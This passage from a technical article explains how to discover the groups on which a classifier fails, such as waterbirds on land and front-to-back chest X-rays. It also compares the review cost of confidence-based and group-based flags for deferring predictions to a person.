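| CelebA | 1% | 25% | 7% | 13% | 2% |
| CivilComments | 7% | 51% | 37% | 13% | 24% |
| MultiNLI | 2% | 4% | 20% | 3% | 4% |

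Selecting examples by errors worked better for finding the minority on the three datasets where it was rare, but selecting by disagreement did better on Waterbirds, where the minority was not rare. The choice of model mattered nearly as much as the choice of signal, since the trained model's errors worked much better than the early model's on CelebA and much worse on MultiNLI. The researchers tried sets of 20 to 500 examples and kept the size that worked best for each selector, so the percentages may come from sets of different sizes.

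A purer set did not always give a better classifier. On CivilComments, half of the trained model's highest-loss examples came from the worst group, but using them gave a worst-group accuracy of only 62.7%. A set chosen by disagreement with the early model was half as pure but gave 79.1%. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that errors pick out the hardest or noisiest examples. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025), training on the 5% of CivilComments with the highest error scores gave a worst-group accuracy of 5.0%, compared with 77.9% for a random 5%. On Waterbirds, the same selection raised worst-group accuracy from 40.5% to 68.5%.

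LaBonte and colleagues interpret disagreement as a form of uncertainty, but they did not test plain low confidence. The two can differ. In their simplified theory, both models use the same features and weight them differently:

$$f(x) = \alpha\, c(x) + \beta\, s(x)$$

Here $c$ is the true feature, $s$ is the shortcut, and $\alpha + \beta$ is the same for both models. The models' outputs then differ by $|\Delta\beta|\,|c(x) - s(x)|$, where $\Delta\beta$ is the difference between their weights on the shortcut.

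Suppose one model has weights of 0.3 on the bird and 0.7 on the background, and the other has 0.6 and 0.4. For a waterbird on water, both features equal 1 and both models output 1. For a waterbird on land, the background is −1, so the outputs are −0.4 and 0.2. The models disagree only about the bird on land, and they would do so whichever of them relied more on the background.

This suggests running two models and flagging inputs for deferral when their predictions differ, which needs no labels and could catch some confident errors. LaBonte and colleagues used disagreement to choose training data and did not measure how well it works for deferral. This flag would fail if both models relied on the background equally.

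### A boundary between right and wrong

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, compared a discovery method directly with confidence. They first run the trained model on held-out images and mark each prediction as right or wrong. For each class, they then fit a linear classifier that predicts this mark from the image's CLIP embedding $z$:

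$$h(z) = w \cdot z + b$$

A negative value means the model probably gets the image wrong. The vector $w$ points from hard images to easy ones in CLIP's space. Since the classifier is linear, it can't memorise individual mistakes and has to rely on something that many of them share.

Their main test used CelebA faces, with age as the label and gender as the shortcut. The training data had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test images but 89% of those the method flagged. The published accuracies imply that these two groups accounted for about 71% of the model's actual errors, so the flagged set contained a higher share of them than a list of the errors would have.

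Their method also picked out these groups more consistently than ranking the images by confidence. It still beat confidence ranking when the held-out data had the same skew as the training data, and when they used CelebA unaltered. In a test on photographs from 20 broad categories, it was better than confidence ranking at finding the subclass they had made rare in each. It also beat Domino on the faces, but they limited Domino to two slices instead of its usual 25.

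The choice of embedding mattered. When Jain and colleagues replaced CLIP with the classifier's own features, the results closely matched the confidence ranking. Features from a general-purpose image network did nearly as well as CLIP, so the advantage seems to come from information that the classifier's own features lack or make hard to use.

They also tested the method on chest X-rays that nobody had annotated for failing groups. Among patients without an effusion, the images the method ranked as hardest were blurrier and darker, but the images with the lowest confidence scores were not. The cause may be how the technician took the image, since a patient who is too ill to stand may need a front-to-back X-ray, which is usually less clear.

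| Patients without an effusion | Share |
|---|---|
| Front-to-back images, of all images | 38.2% |
| Images that the model got wrong | 12.6% |
| Images that the method flagged | 28.1% |
| Front-to-back images, of those the model got wrong | 55.4% |
| Front-to-back images, of those the method flagged | 59.8% |

These figures imply that the model was wrong on about 18% of the front-to-back images and 9% of the others. The method flagged 44% of the front-to-back images. That is a modest result, but it led the researchers to a weakness they could describe, which the images with the lowest confidence scores had not revealed.

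Both rankings in these tests worked within each true class, which required the test images' labels. A hospital doesn't have the label for a new X-ray.

### Searching the confident predictions

Lakkaraju and colleagues looked only at predictions with a confidence above 0.65, which a threshold at that level would let through. Their method treats the model as a black box and pays a person to label selected inputs:

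1. Take the inputs that the model confidently assigns to a class where mistakes are costly.
2. Divide them into parts with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description.
3. Label one input from each part.
4. Keep choosing the part that looks most promising, based on the errors found there so far and on how uncertain that estimate still is.

The fourth step is a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which balances searching where it has already found errors against exploring elsewhere. The researchers tested it on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. They set aside half for training and kept only the black dogs and non-black cats in that half. The algorithm often sampled the parts of the data with white chihuahuas and brown dogs, but rarely the part with white cats, since the model had learned to classify those correctly.

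With one label allowed for every five confident predictions, the method did better than sampling at random, choosing inputs unlike the training data, or choosing the least confident first. The last comparison ranks only inputs already above the confidence threshold, so it doesn't test ordinary confidence flagging. The researchers also report results as regret, the shortfall from the best possible search, a measure that doesn't show how many errors a developer would find.

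The method depends on errors clustering in parts of the data that the available features can describe. The researchers acknowledge that without such features, no algorithm would do better than a blind search.

### Turning a discovered group into a flag

A discovered group can help with new inputs only if there is a rule for deciding which of them belong to it. Most of the methods above assign inputs to groups using the true label, which isn't available for new inputs.

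An error set is a list of examples, so a developer has to train a classifier to recognise new inputs like them. Jain and colleagues train linear classifiers that do this, but they train one per class, and the true class of a new input is unknown. A person could also help define the group. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person confirm whether selected examples belong to a slice, then trains a classifier to extend those judgements to the rest. It tests this method on toxic comments.

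If the model's prediction replaces a missing label, the rule for a discovered group misses all of the group's errors. Suppose the group is waterbirds on land. The rule becomes "images on land that the model classifies as waterbirds". Misclassified waterbirds on land are predicted to be landbirds, so the rule excludes them.

The next table shows the effect on Waterbirds, calculated by applying the test accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured to the training-set counts. The calculation assumes that the flag always identifies the background correctly.

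| Prediction and background | Images | Errors | What the errors really show | Images to review per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, on land | 65 | 24 | Landbirds on land | 2.7 |
| Landbird, on water | 174 | 39 | Waterbirds on water | 4.5 |
| Waterbird, on water | 1,067 | 49 | Landbirds on water | 22 |
| Landbird, on land | 3,489 | 15 | Waterbirds on land | 227 |

The first two rows have high error rates, but all of those errors come from the majority groups. The misclassified waterbirds on land are in the last row, mixed with 3,473 correctly classified landbirds.

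Averaging out the label is better than guessing it. In Domino's mixture model, with a weight of 1 on labels and predictions, the label's probabilities within a slice add up to 1, so the term disappears:

$$P(S_j \mid z, \hat y) \;\propto\; P(S_j)\,P(z \mid S_j)\,P(\hat y \mid S_j)$$

Membership now depends only on the embedding $z$ and the prediction $\hat y$. If 95% of the labels in a slice are "waterbird" and the model misclassifies a waterbird as "landbird", using that prediction as the missing label would make the bird 19 times less likely to belong to the slice than using its true label. Domino's usual weight of 10 raises this factor to about six trillion.

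A flag lacks the information that separated the error from the correct predictions around it. The embedding has to distinguish a waterbird in a forest from the many landbirds in forests, which the classifier failed to do. CLIP may manage this for some images. But if a flag could reliably pick out the 15 errors in the last row, the developer could change those predictions to "waterbird" and would not need a person to review them.

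Clusters formed within classes, as in GEORGE, also depend on labels, which new inputs lack. If the developer uses the predicted class instead, every misclassified input is assigned to a cluster from the wrong class, so the developer has to compare each new input with the clusters of all classes. On Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE clustered only the loss component, which without the label contains little more than the model's confidence.

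A group flag works best when a person or a program can recognise the group without knowing the correct label. For example, they can recognise the angle of an X-ray without knowing the diagnosis. A flag for "collapsed lungs without a chest drain" works poorly, because without the diagnosis it becomes a flag for "X-rays without a chest drain", which describes most healthy patients.

Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid the problem because they form their parts from an input's features, its predicted class and the model's confidence. They use true labels only to find the parts with many errors. They suggest withholding the model's prediction whenever a new input falls into such a part, which is already a complete rule for deferring to a person.

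### What each flag costs

Suppose a model makes 19 errors on 950 majority inputs and 20 errors on 50 minority inputs. Flagging the 100 inputs with the lowest confidence catches 15 of the majority errors and 4 of the minority errors.

A group flag with 90% recall and 20% precision marks 225 inputs, including 45 of the 50 minority inputs. If it marks misclassified minority inputs at the same rate as correctly classified ones, it catches 18 minority errors. If the 180 majority inputs it marks have the typical majority error rate, it also catches about 4 majority errors.

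The last column of the table shows the results of using both flags together, assuming that 10 of the 100 low-confidence inputs are from the minority and that the two flags are unrelated within each group. A person corrects every error that either flag catches.

| | Confidence flag | Group flag | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to review | 100 | 225 | 299 |
| Majority errors caught, of 19 | 15 | 4 | 16 |
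| Minority errors caught, of 20 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Reviews per error caught | 5.3 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Reviews per minority error caught | 25 | 12.5 | 16 |
| Majority error rate afterwards | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Minority error rate afterwards | 32% | 4% | 3% |

The confidence flag needs fewer reviews per error caught. It would probably also catch as many errors as the group flag for the same number of reviews. After the first 100 inputs, 20 errors remain among the other 900. Even if the next 125 inputs had only this average error rate, reviewing them would catch about three more, for a total of 22, the same as the group flag. To match the confidence flag's 5.3 reviews per error, the group flag would need a precision of about 45%.

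The group flag is better for the minority, lowering its error rate from 40% to 4%, compared with 32% for the confidence flag. This assumes that misclassified minority members are as easy to find as correctly classified ones, which the Waterbirds example shows is optimistic. If the group flag still marked 225 inputs but caught only 9 of the 20 minority errors, it would take 25 reviews to catch each one, no better than the confidence flag. If it used the prediction in place of the label, it would catch none of them.

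In the example, adding the group flag to the confidence flag requires 199 more reviews and catches about 15 more errors, or 13 reviews per error. Reviewing the remaining inputs at random would take 45 reviews per error. Using both flags is worthwhile if catching one more error justifies 13 reviews, which seems likely for a collapsed lung that would otherwise go untreated but not for a mislabelled photograph of a bird.

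A developer can check whether the second flag is needed by counting the group's errors above the confidence threshold in labelled validation data. If there are few, the confidence flag is enough. If most of the group's confident predictions are wrong, as in the constructed group that started at 40% accuracy, raising the threshold will make the remaining answers for that group less reliable. It would then be safer to defer the whole group, if a rule can recognise it, or to retrain the model.
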